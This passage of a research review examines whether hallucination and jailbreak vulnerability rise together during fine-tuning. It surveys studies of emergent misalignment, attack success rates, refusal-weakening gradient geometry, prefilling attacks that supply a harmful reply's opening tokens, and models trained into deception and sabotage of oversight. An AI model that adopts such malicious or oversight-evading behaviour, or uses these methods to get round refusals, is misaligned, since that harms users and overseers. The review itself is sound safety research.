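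Results also differed between safety benchmarks. Under hallucination steering, HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores approached zero on both Qwen models, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another refusal benchmark, levelled off at 25–30% on the smaller model and 37–43% on the larger. Under sycophancy steering on the larger Qwen model, HarmBench ASR began and ended at 48%, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Depending on the benchmark, safety therefore appeared unchanged, improved or seriously worse. Each benchmark used its own judge, so some of these differences may come from the scoring rather than the requests.

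### Which failure appears first

Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning can show the order in which failures develop, which a final checkpoint alone can't. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) saved a checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps during LoRA fine-tuning. GPT-4.1-mini scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for evil, meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate. There were six runs, one for each of three versions (normal, mildly wrong and strongly wrong) of a set of 9,986 medical examples and a set of 7,444 mathematical examples.

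In the runs on wrong medical data, the hallucination score jumped almost immediately and peaked at about 95. The evil score rose later, reaching 31 by step 20 with the mildly wrong data and 47 with the strongly wrong data. In the mathematics runs, hallucination rose above 60 but evil stayed below 1. Clean data left both scores near zero. The same base model, trained the same way, therefore developed both failures on one subject and only hallucination on another. The data-dependent view predicts this result, though it concerns malice rather than jailbreaks.

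The size of the lag is less certain than the order. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* and the accompanying conference slides both give 18 to 22 checkpoints. But the slides show hallucination rising at step 2 and evil starting at steps 14–16, which is a lag of only 6 or 7 checkpoints at one checkpoint every two steps. A lag of 18 checkpoints would put the onset of evil at about step 38, long after the score of 47 at step 20 (own arithmetic). The longer figure may refer to some other pair of events, such as the peaks, but the slides give no explanation.

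Park and colleagues propose using hallucination as an early warning of malicious behaviour. They hypothesise that hallucination appears first because a model already learned to produce unsupported claims in its original training, whereas malicious behaviour appears only after fine-tuning overcomes heavy safety training. They didn't test this explanation, or whether stopping a run when hallucination rises prevents malicious behaviour. In mathematics, the warning would have been a false alarm, since malicious behaviour didn't follow.

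The medical result is also harder to interpret because coherence on the prompts that tested for evil fell by 25%, compared with less than 3.5% in mathematics. Some high evil scores could therefore come from incoherent answers.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), another study of medical data, found the reverse order. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. They tested general alignment with 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about how the speaker would react to a betrayal, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. All 12 models lost alignment, which began to fail on average 38.6% of the way through fine-tuning, by the study's measure of progress. Only seven lost truthfulness, which in those models held until 88.1% on average.

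Fabrication came first in one study and last in the other, which a single quantity with fixed thresholds can't explain. But the studies used different measures, and that may be enough to account for the reversal. A model that has begun to invent medical details might still avoid the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The medical advice also overlapped with the alignment test, which included questions about harm and safety. In both studies, the behaviour closest to the training data may have changed first.

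### Many datasets and larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. In their main experiment, they trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. They used two random seeds for most models. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 combinations of model and seed, and alignment fell in seven. Both fell in only five of the 15 combinations where at least one fell.

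An overlap of five is close to what chance would produce. The study gives seven as 28% of all combinations, which implies a total of 25. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide in 13 × 7 / 25, or about 3.6, combinations, and an overlap of five or more would occur about 22% of the time (own arithmetic, treating the combinations as independent). The experiment therefore provides little evidence of a link, though it doesn't rule one out. GPT-4o, tested separately, did get worse on both measures, with untruthful answers on TruthfulQA rising by 19.5 percentage points and misaligned completions by 13.4.

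The two failures also developed differently during training. Loss of truthfulness correlated with how well the model had learned to write insecure code (0.62 on average), but misalignment barely did (0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein avoided prompts that invite harm, so their alignment test doesn't measure compliance with harmful requests.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured behaviours closer to the two at issue. They fine-tuned eight open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after, including hallucination and dangerous content. The dangerous-content test uses 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and similar sets. Most ask for harm directly, so the result resembles an attack success rate measured without jailbreak prompts.

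They express each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A behaviour that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Hallucination | Dangerous content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.730 | 0.643 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.406 | 0.275 | 0.333 |
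| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.172 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.271 | 0.105 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.262 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.003 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

Across the eight models, the correlation between the shifts in hallucination and dangerous content is 0.95, or 0.91 without Ministral, the most extreme case (own calculation). This is the best evidence from fine-tuning that the two failures rise together. Nearly all the models that became much worse on one measure also became worse on the other. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced an overall shift close to zero, so the content of the bad answers caused most of the change.

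However, this correlation isn't evidence of a specific link between hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability. Hallucination correlates even more strongly with discrimination, at 0.99 (own arithmetic), and nobody has proposed a mechanism specific to that pair. A simpler explanation is that some models change a great deal under harmful fine-tuning and others hardly change at all. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little only because its unusual architecture left LoRA less to modify. Averages over 13 datasets also hide any dataset that affected the two behaviours differently.

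The shifts also differ in size. On Gemma-3-12B, hallucination rose by 20% of the maximum possible increase, and dangerous content by 8%. Every entry comes from training with a single seed. Ministral lost almost seven points on capability tests, so part of its rise in wrong answers may be due to lost knowledge. The scoring excludes incoherent replies, which became more common on all eight models, so the remaining replies may not be typical.

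Two of the 13 datasets, one for hallucination and one for sycophancy, came from the trait collections of Chen and colleagues. The average shift in behaviours other than the trained one was similar for both, at 0.31 after training on the hallucination data and 0.33 after the sycophancy data. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, by contrast, hallucination data appeared far more damaging than sycophancy data. That difference may be specific to refusals, since an average over seven behaviours can hide a large gap in one of them, or to the three models or the data used in the audit.

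A dataset's label isn't enough to predict its effect, either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-OSS and Qwen models of up to 235 billion parameters on two other sycophancy datasets and scored them on both TruthfulQA and StrongREJECT. No measure of misalignment rose by as much as five points. Since hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability both changed little, the result is compatible with almost any view of how they are related.

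Among these studies, that is the largest set of models scored for both truthfulness and harmful compliance. Schreiber and Goldstein tested larger ones but didn't measure compliance. Nobody seems to have published both measures for fine-tuned versions of the leading commercial models of 2026.

Some training data affect one kind of misconduct but not others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found broad misalignment after training on bad advice in many subjects. Training models to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the models broadly misaligned. When the training data mixed right and wrong answers, the results depended on the share of wrong ones.

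*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tried to forecast such side effects. Its best predictor was the pattern of side effects in other models trained on the same data with the same method, which supports the view that both matter. Much of the change was unrelated to the targeted trait. After supervised fine-tuning, the drift caused by training on data that targeted no particular trait predicted the side effects with a rank correlation of 0.58.

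The same study found that training on one trait often raised another without the reverse being true. Measurements from the reversed pairs correlated with the side effects of supervised fine-tuning at only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Finding that hallucination data weaken refusals is therefore poor evidence that training a model to comply with harmful requests will make it hallucinate.

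### Preference training and reasoning training

Developers rarely train models on hallucinations or bad advice on purpose, so ordinary post-training, which aims to make models more helpful and better behaved, is a more realistic test. It also improves some measures and worsens others.

An early example is *More RLHF, More Trust?*, which trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Besides the loss of truthfulness described earlier, it measured four behaviours. The models failed to recognise fewer immoral acts, missing 56.8% before training and 38.3% or 40.3% afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Toxic language barely changed. Leaks of private information increased by 12%, and agreement with stereotyped statements rose from less than 40% to more than 80%.

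The study suggests that preference for helpful answers taught the models to agree with users, which would explain the stereotypes. It did not test jailbreaks, and recognising that an act is wrong is a different skill from refusing to help with it. The study is useful here as an early example, available by 2024, of one training method improving an ethical measure and worsening a factual one on the same models.

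Later work can locate such changes more precisely because the developers of the open OLMo-3 model released checkpoints from each training stage. After its initial training, the model went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took persona vectors from the initial training and added them to the model after each stage. The effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only after DPO, so preference training seems to have made both traits harder to bring out. The study didn't include a hallucination vector.

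*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) followed the same series of checkpoints and found that the preference for faithful summaries weakened at the same stage, but only on some topics. It measured whether each checkpoint preferred the faithful or the unfaithful summaries in a fixed set. On texts about safety topics, DPO sharply weakened the preference for faithful summaries, and later training only partly restored it. On other texts, DPO made little difference, and the finished model preferred faithful summaries more strongly than the base model did.

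An unfaithful summary is a form of hallucination, since the source text doesn't support it. This result therefore supports a limited version of the trade-off, in which safety training makes a model less faithful to what it reads, but only on topics where safety matters. Averaging over all the summaries could have hidden this loss of faithfulness.

Training a model to reason can make it refuse too much in some cases and too little in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Models trained on written-out reasoning refused to judge 82.7% of simple moral questions, up from 0.5%, and refused 73.6% of factual questions about events before their knowledge cut-off. Their toxicity score under a neutral prompt also rose, from 17.7% to 41.9%.

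A greater tendency to decline therefore didn't make these models safer in general, which fits poorly with the idea that both failures depend on a single level of readiness to answer. Kini and colleagues also report that safety on adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%, equivalent to a rise in ASR from 20% to 80%. That figure comes from a different group of models, trained to imitate a stronger model, so it can't be combined with the refusal rates above. Kini and colleagues didn't measure hallucination directly. The closest measure is their factual test, but accuracy on it was near zero largely because the models declined to answer.

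*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured both truthfulness and attack success rate (ASR) in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 33.5% for truthfulness. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone scored almost 13 points lower, at 20.8%, but had a comparable ASR. The models differ in both training data and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

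## Whether aligned gradients stay aligned

The cosine between the hallucination and jailbreak gradients at the starting weights describes only the next small step of fine-tuning. A run may take thousands of steps, and both gradients change as the weights move, so the starting cosine may not forecast how the two behaviours change over the full run. A reliable forecast made before training would be useful, because fine-tuning a model and then testing both behaviours is expensive. Jin and colleagues report cosines of about 0.93, but these probably concern changes to the input rather than the weights.

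### Two losses that agree and then part

Take a model with two weights, x and y, and two losses:

A = ½[10(x − 1)² + (y − 2)²]

B = ½[10(x − 1)² + (y + 2)²]

Both losses are lowest at x = 1, but A is lowest at y = 2 and B at y = −2. The factor of 10 makes both much steeper in x than in y. Training starts at (0, 0) and descends on A alone, with a step size of 0.05. (All the arithmetic in this example is our own.)

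A has gradient (10(x − 1), y − 2) and B has gradient (10(x − 1), y + 2). At the start these are (−10, −2) and (−10, 2). Their dot product is 100 − 4 = 96 and each has length √104, so the cosine is 96/104, or 0.92. The opposing y components barely lower the cosine, because x contributes 100 to the dot product and y only −4.

Each step halves the distance between x and 1, but removes only 5% of the distance between y and 2. After k steps,

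x = 1 − 0.5^k and y = 2 − 2 × 0.95^k.

Substituting these into the second loss gives

B = 5 × 0.25^k + 2(2 − 0.95^k)².

| Step | Loss A | Loss B | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 3.46 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 2.69 | −0.43 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 2.83 | −0.81 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.93 | −1.00 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 7.00 | −1.00 |
| 80 | 0.00 | 7.87 | −1.00 |

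By step 3, x has covered 87.5% of the distance to its target and y only 14%. x's contribution to the dot product has dropped from 100 to 1.56, while y's is still −3.92, so the cosine is negative. From then on, almost all the movement is in y, which lowers loss A and raises loss B. Loss B returns to its starting value by step 40 and ends near 8.

The one-step rule gives the right direction at every step if we recompute the cosine each time. For example, the cosine is positive at step 2, just before B falls, and negative at step 3, just before B rises. But it is a mistake to extrapolate from the initial dot product, which predicts that B will fall by 0.05 × 96 = 4.8 per step, or 384 over 80 steps, from a starting value of 7.

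In a language model, x might stand for a confident, direct style of answering and y for content that affects the two losses differently. If A is the loss for a false answer and B is the loss for a harmful one, both answers become more likely for three steps. After that, the false answer continues to become more likely, while the harmful one becomes less likely.

The forecast also depends on the checkpoint. At (1, 0), where the model has already learned the style, the gradients of the same two losses have a cosine of −1. The step at which the cosine turns negative depends on the step size, and with a step size of 0.005 it turns negative at step 32 instead of step 3.

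### How curvature bends a run

In this example, moving x never changes the gradient for y. In a real network, moving one weight usually changes the gradient for many others. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and t the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). For small t, the weights move by about

−t g + ½t² H g.

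The first term moves the weights in a straight line down the initial gradient, g. The second curves their path and can move them in directions where g had no component.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this second term to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Earlier work suggested that safety depends on a small number of directions in weight space. An unrelated update should hardly move the weights along them, because a random direction in n dimensions has about d/n of its squared length in any chosen set of d perpendicular directions. For 100 directions among a billion weights, that is one part in ten million (own arithmetic). But Springer and colleagues argue that training bends towards the sensitive directions over time, even when it starts perpendicular to them.

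They measure a safety skill by the average log-probability of ideal answers, and assume that the original model matches the ideal probabilities. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker local condition. They use the Fisher information matrix F to find which directions of weight change affect the answers most, because a small weight change d produces a KL divergence of about ½ dᵀFd between the old and new outputs.

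Their theory applies when three conditions hold:

- a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity in F
- the initial gradient g is almost perpendicular to those directions, with a component of at most ε
- the bending term Hg has a component along them of at least γ, after weighting by sensitivity.

Under these conditions, they show that the weighted movement along the sensitive directions is at least ½γt² − εt, up to an error of order t³. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so they conclude that damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by at least 16. They offer this as an explanation for sudden safety failures and call the degradation "structurally inevitable" under their conditions.

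The result about movement supports the main warning, since a path that starts perpendicular may not stay perpendicular. The t⁴ law is less secure because its proof subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The lower bound on the damage can therefore be negative, and a negative bound doesn't rule out zero damage.

A small counterexample shows that this gap matters (own algebra). Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which start at zero, and training shifts its log-odds of refusing a harmful request by v − ½u². The fine-tuning loss is −u − uv, and the steps are infinitely small. At the start, only v affects refusal, the gradient lies entirely along u, and the bending term lies entirely along v, so all three conditions hold. After a short time t, u is about t and v is about ½t². The weights have moved in the sensitive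 direction, as the theory predicts, but v and −½u² almost cancel, so the log-odds shift by only about −t⁴/8. At t = 0.5, v has moved by 0.128 and the log-odds by 0.008. The damage depends on the square of the shift, so it grows as t⁸, which is far less than t⁴ for small t.

Geometrically, the weights that preserve refusal form a curved valley, and training follows the curve. Another appendix allows the sensitive directions to change, but requires the bending to be stronger than their rotation. The counterexample doesn't meet this requirement, which the main statement of the law leaves out. Whether safety must degrade therefore depends on whether the bending is stronger than the rotation in a real model.

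### What the experiments tested

The experiments don't measure either effect. Springer and colleagues say the calculation needed for the bending term takes too much compute, and they don't test whether damage grows as t⁴. Instead, they check whether F is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with those directions tracks the harm done by fine-tuning.

The check on F used 100 safe answers and compressed each block of weights to 4,096 dimensions. For any model, an estimate from 100 gradients can show sensitivity in at most 100 directions (my own algebra). The method would therefore produce some concentration with any text, so showing that safety is unusual would require comparing these gradients with gradients from other text.

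To test for overlap, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. A judge model scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 100 maths problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
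| 100 instructions chosen by their gradients | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| 100 items of bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| 100 harmful replies | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made both models much more willing to give harmful replies, but the study didn't measure whether they also stated more falsehoods. Training on the same 100 maths problems barely affected LLaMA but greatly weakened Qwen's refusals. LLaMA's harmfulness score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after LoRA training on either maths or dialogue summaries, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

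The overlap score combines each run's weight change with F. When all the weights were trained, the score generally separated the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the harmless ones, although it missed the instructions selected by their gradients. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harm. The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It could serve that purpose, but only after fine-tuning is finished, because it requires the final weight change. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a large update can score highly even if it isn't especially aligned with the sensitive directions.

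### Curvature for refusals and for facts

Initial gradients predict harm inconsistently. In the table, instructions chosen by their gradients did much more damage than random ones when all of LLaMA's weights were trained, but slightly less with LoRA. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared harmless examples whose gradients ranked highest for conflict with safety, those that ranked lowest, and a random selection. All three weakened refusals to a comparable degree. In their experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise an aligned model's attack success rate (ASR) from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

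Guo and colleagues also come close to measuring factuality and refusal together. They estimated F separately from 100 refusals of harmful requests and from 100 correct answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. This provides the comparison missing from the earlier check on F. In the model before safety training, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights held a weighted average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. Safety does seem more concentrated than this kind of factual knowledge.

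Guo and colleagues then trained on 100 harmless examples and measured sharpness, the sensitivity of the most sensitive direction. In one part of the final layer, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. SciQ accuracy fell by only about 10%. They conclude that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. In support, they report that starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights.

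Weaker refusals might have caused the rise in sharpness, rather than the reverse. The gradient of −log p shrinks as p approaches 1, so a model that is almost certain to refuse has small gradients and looks flat. If the probability of a refusal token fell from 99% to 96.7%, 1 − p would grow by a factor of 3.3 and (1 − p)² by a factor of about 11 (my calculation), which is enough to produce the reported rise. Weaker refusals wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same time, so the location of the change may still be informative.

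Sharpness also can't show whether two losses agree. In the worked example, A and B have the same curvature everywhere but are lowest at opposite values of y. Researchers would have to compare the gradients themselves to find out whether factuality and refusal training move the weights in the same direction. Guo and colleagues don't report the cosine between these gradients, and their measurements after harmless training come from two different models, one previously trained for safety and the other for science questions.

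Springer and colleagues don't compare factual and refusal gradients either. A direct test would measure the cosine between the two gradients in the same weights at successive checkpoints and compare it with actual changes in false answers and ASR. Without that test, the curvature results can't show whether the two behaviours begin aligned, become aligned later or remain nearly independent.

### How training on one answer changes others

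Training on one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that are not in the training data. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, divide this effect into three parts. In a simple model that predicts one label, a training step of size s changes the log-probabilities for another input by about

−s × A × K × G.

G is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the answer in the training data. K measures how similarly the two inputs affect the weights. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and is not the loss called A in the worked example. For language models, the calculation sums the effects of all the tokens in the training answer.

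This is the one-step rule with the dot product split into its causes, which change at different speeds. If training raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 90%, its gap falls from 0.9 to 0.1 (own arithmetic). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, found that K was steadier. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the sizes of the similarities changed a lot, but their ranking stayed fairly stable after a messy early period. If the same is true of language models, the initial gradients may show which answers training will affect most, but not whether their probability will end up higher or lower.

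Language models can show this reversal. Ren trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred replies from dialogue datasets, then tracked the probability of several kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the trained replies became more likely at first and less likely later, while scrambled text became less likely throughout. Ren attributes the reversal to similarity: training on a reply initially makes similar replies more likely too, but this effect weakens as the model learns the reply. Because probabilities must add up to 1, further increases for the trained reply then make other replies less likely.

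In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, one kind of wrong answer became more probable throughout training, though more slowly than the correct answer. It was the preferred reply to a different training question. The model learns each reply from the question it belongs to, and some of that learning spreads to similar questions. They suggest that this could make a model hallucinate by using facts or phrases from one answer in another. They call this explanation hypothetical, and they measured the probabilities of replies they had selected, not how often the models wrote false ones.

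The same process could affect jailbreaks. If a harmful request resembles harmless ones in the training data, learning to answer those might make the model more likely to answer the harmful one too. Hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability would then rise during the same run, but by different amounts, because the first depends on how similar factual questions are to each other and the second on how similar harmful requests are to harmless ones. Ren didn't test refusals, so this is only an extension of the account.

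When a training step lowers the probability of an unwanted answer, much of the lost probability goes to whichever answer was already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and one large step pushes down the third. In a simple softmax model, the new probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1% (own arithmetic). The top answer gains 11 points, even though the unwanted one started with only 5. If the top answer is a refusal, the model becomes safer, but if it is a popular misconception, penalising a different falsehood makes the misconception more likely.

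### Why the first few words can mislead

A gradient comparison also depends on which tokens the losses include. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same three-part formula to models that refuse too often, but uses only the first token of the reply to keep the calculation manageable. This is reasonable for refusals, which often begin with a recognisable phrase, but it can miss what a model does after that token.

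A model might give the first token of a 50-token harmful answer a probability of 1%, and each later token 90% once the earlier ones are in place. The first token then contributes 4.6 to the loss and the other 49 contribute a total of 5.2. If fine-tuning lowers the first token's probability to 0.1%, its loss rises to 6.9 (own arithmetic) and the model looks safer. But an attacker who can supply the opening words bypasses that token, and the model continues the answer as readily as before.

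A false name or date often comes late in a reply. Gradients computed on the opening tokens of a false answer and a harmful answer may therefore agree simply because both answers begin in a confident, helpful style, and they would reflect little of the content that makes one false and the other dangerous.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that safety training concentrates on early tokens. They reason that early tokens depend on less context and influence everything after them, so they receive stronger gradients, while later tokens receive too little training signal. They define the gradient size at each position but don't plot it. Their evidence is that the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model on harmful prompts falls from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on.

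That pattern shows where safety training changed the output, but not why. These models are transformers, in which every token passes through the same number of layers and attention can reach distant words directly, so a later position doesn't necessarily mean a weaker gradient. The gap term G in Ren's formula suggests a simpler explanation. Once a reply has begun with an apology and a refusal, the base model may already predict the rest well, which leaves little for training to correct. Plotting gradient size by position, for both refusals and ordinary text, would help distinguish the two explanations.

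Bach and colleagues tested the later tokens by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the first four tokens of a harmful reply, an attack that succeeded 47.5% of the time. Throughout the reply, they then lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the aligned model did, and the success rate fell to 0.2%. The TruthfulQA score rose only from 45.6 to 46.3, so a large change in jailbreak vulnerability came with almost no change on this measure of truthfulness.

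Fine-tuning gave a different result. Bach and colleagues trained three models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then applied a repair that extends safety training to later tokens. They scored the models on harmful requests with a "harmfulness rejection rate". Lower is better, so the rate is presumably the share of these requests that the model failed to reject.

| Model | Failures to reject: original → after Dolly → after repair | TruthfulQA: original → after Dolly → after repair |
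|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% → 25.5% → 1.0% | 45.5 → 39.0 → 46.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0% → 24.7% → 0.5% | 56.3 → 44.5 → 54.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% → 21.4% → 0.3% | 37.2 → 32.3 → 35.6 |

On all three models, ordinary fine-tuning worsened both measures, and the repair largely reversed both changes. This is good evidence that the two can move together under a realistic training procedure, but they could do so without a specific link between them. The repair trains the model to imitate a teacher based mainly on the aligned model, which could restore any behaviour that fine-tuning had disturbed. On Llama-2, another method, Safe LoRA, reduced failures to reject to zero while TruthfulQA reached only 33.1, so refusals could recover almost completely without a similar recovery in truthfulness.

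## How the objective and regularisation change the relation

The contrast between Safe LoRA and the teacher-based repair shows that the relation between the two failures can depend on the method. If this is true in general, coupling results from the training objective, any regularisation and the optimiser's settings, rather than being a fixed property of a model.

The effect on refusal also depends on the model being fine-tuned. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss for harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. If so, the model determines how refusal depends on the weights, and the fine-tuning recipe determines how far and in which direction the weights move.

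### What a regulariser can do to two measures

A toy model with invented numbers shows why the type of regulariser matters. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by x and y, which raises the rate of false answers by 2x + y points and the attack success rate (ASR) by 5y points.

| Change to the training | Movement (x, y) | False answers | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | +10 | +10 |
| Halve all movement | (2, 1) | +5 | +5 |
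| Block movement in y | (4, 0) | +8 | 0 |
| Add safety examples that push y down by 3 | (4, −1) | +7 | −5 |

Halving how far the weights move improves both measures equally and leaves them as closely related as before. It would do the same for any two measures that worsen as the weights move, so a joint improvement under this kind of regularisation is weak evidence of a shared cause. Blocking y separates the measures, because false answers depend mostly on x. Adding safety examples separates them further, but this changes the data as well as the objective, so the further separation can't be attributed to regularisation.

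Even a uniform limit on how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights can affect two measures unequally, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's weights. Its refusals disappeared at one noise level, while its scores on ordinary instructions declined only slowly as the noise increased. Halving how far the weights of such a model move might preserve nearly all its refusals and change little else.

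### Six objectives, one set of maths problems

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six objectives on each of four datasets to isolate the effect of the objective. One of the datasets was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Every run used the same LoRA settings, learning rate and batch size, and runs ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 training tokens. The researchers measured ASR with five prompt-based attacks, which use techniques such as role-play and translation.

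Let p(y | x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x. Some of the objectives compare a preferred answer y⁺ with a rejected answer y⁻, using

Δ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

As printed in the paper, with σ again converting any number into one between 0 and 1, the six losses are:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** −log p(y | x).
- **Conditional fine-tuning (CFT):** −log p(y | c, x), where c is a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" that comes before the prompt, both in training and in use.
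- **Inoculation prompting:** −log p(y | x′), where x′ is the prompt with an added request for some unwanted behaviour. Half of the prompts get such a request, in the hope that the model will learn to show the behaviour only when asked.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** −log σ(βΔ), where β sets how sharply the loss responds to Δ.
- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO):** −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ(Δ), with λ = 0.05.
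- **KL-regularised fine-tuning:** task loss − λ KL(model ‖ reference), with λ = 0.001.

(The printed Δ is a simplification. Standard DPO also compares each probability with a reference model's, and ORPO normally uses odds, p/(1 − p), rather than probabilities.)

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that attack success rate (ASR) was similar under all six objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but diverged with more training, and the models trained with SFT and DPO became the most vulnerable. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, the ORPO model had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while the inoculation model had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

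ORPO is therefore 0.6 points safer than inoculation but 13.5 points less accurate (own arithmetic). A model that learns less during fine-tuning may also lose fewer of its refusals. As the title of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) suggests, an ASR is hard to interpret without the task score.

The averages over all budgets and attacks fit the headline much less well.

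| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| CFT | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

On GSM8K, KL regularisation had the highest average ASR and plain SFT the second lowest. Their 95% intervals, 9.9–13.1% and 7.3–9.7% respectively, do not overlap. If all the objectives started with the same ASR and SFT's then rose fastest, SFT should have one of the highest averages. The choice of attack doesn't seem to explain the mismatch, because Vennemeyer and colleagues report the steepest rise for SFT both under a single persona-based attack and in the average over their prompt-based attacks. On the other three datasets, the objectives differ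 by at most 1.6 points, with margins of error of about ±1.8 points, so no objective is clearly best there.

The data weren't fully matched either. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected texts for DPO and ORPO, which is effectively a safety signal. CFT and inoculation prompting changed the prompts. Only SFT and KL regularisation used the same examples in the same form, so they give the study's cleanest comparison of objectives. KL regularisation did 3.0 points worse than SFT on GSM8K and 0.3 to 0.9 points better on the other datasets (own arithmetic).

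The unsafe answers probably explain part of ORPO's result. The slope of the term −λ log σ(Δ) has size λ(1 − σ(Δ)). This is less than 1% of λ when the model strongly prefers the safe answer, for example at Δ = 5, and 50% of λ when it has no preference, at Δ = 0 (own algebra). The term therefore has almost no effect until the preference for the safe answer weakens, and then it strengthens that preference again.

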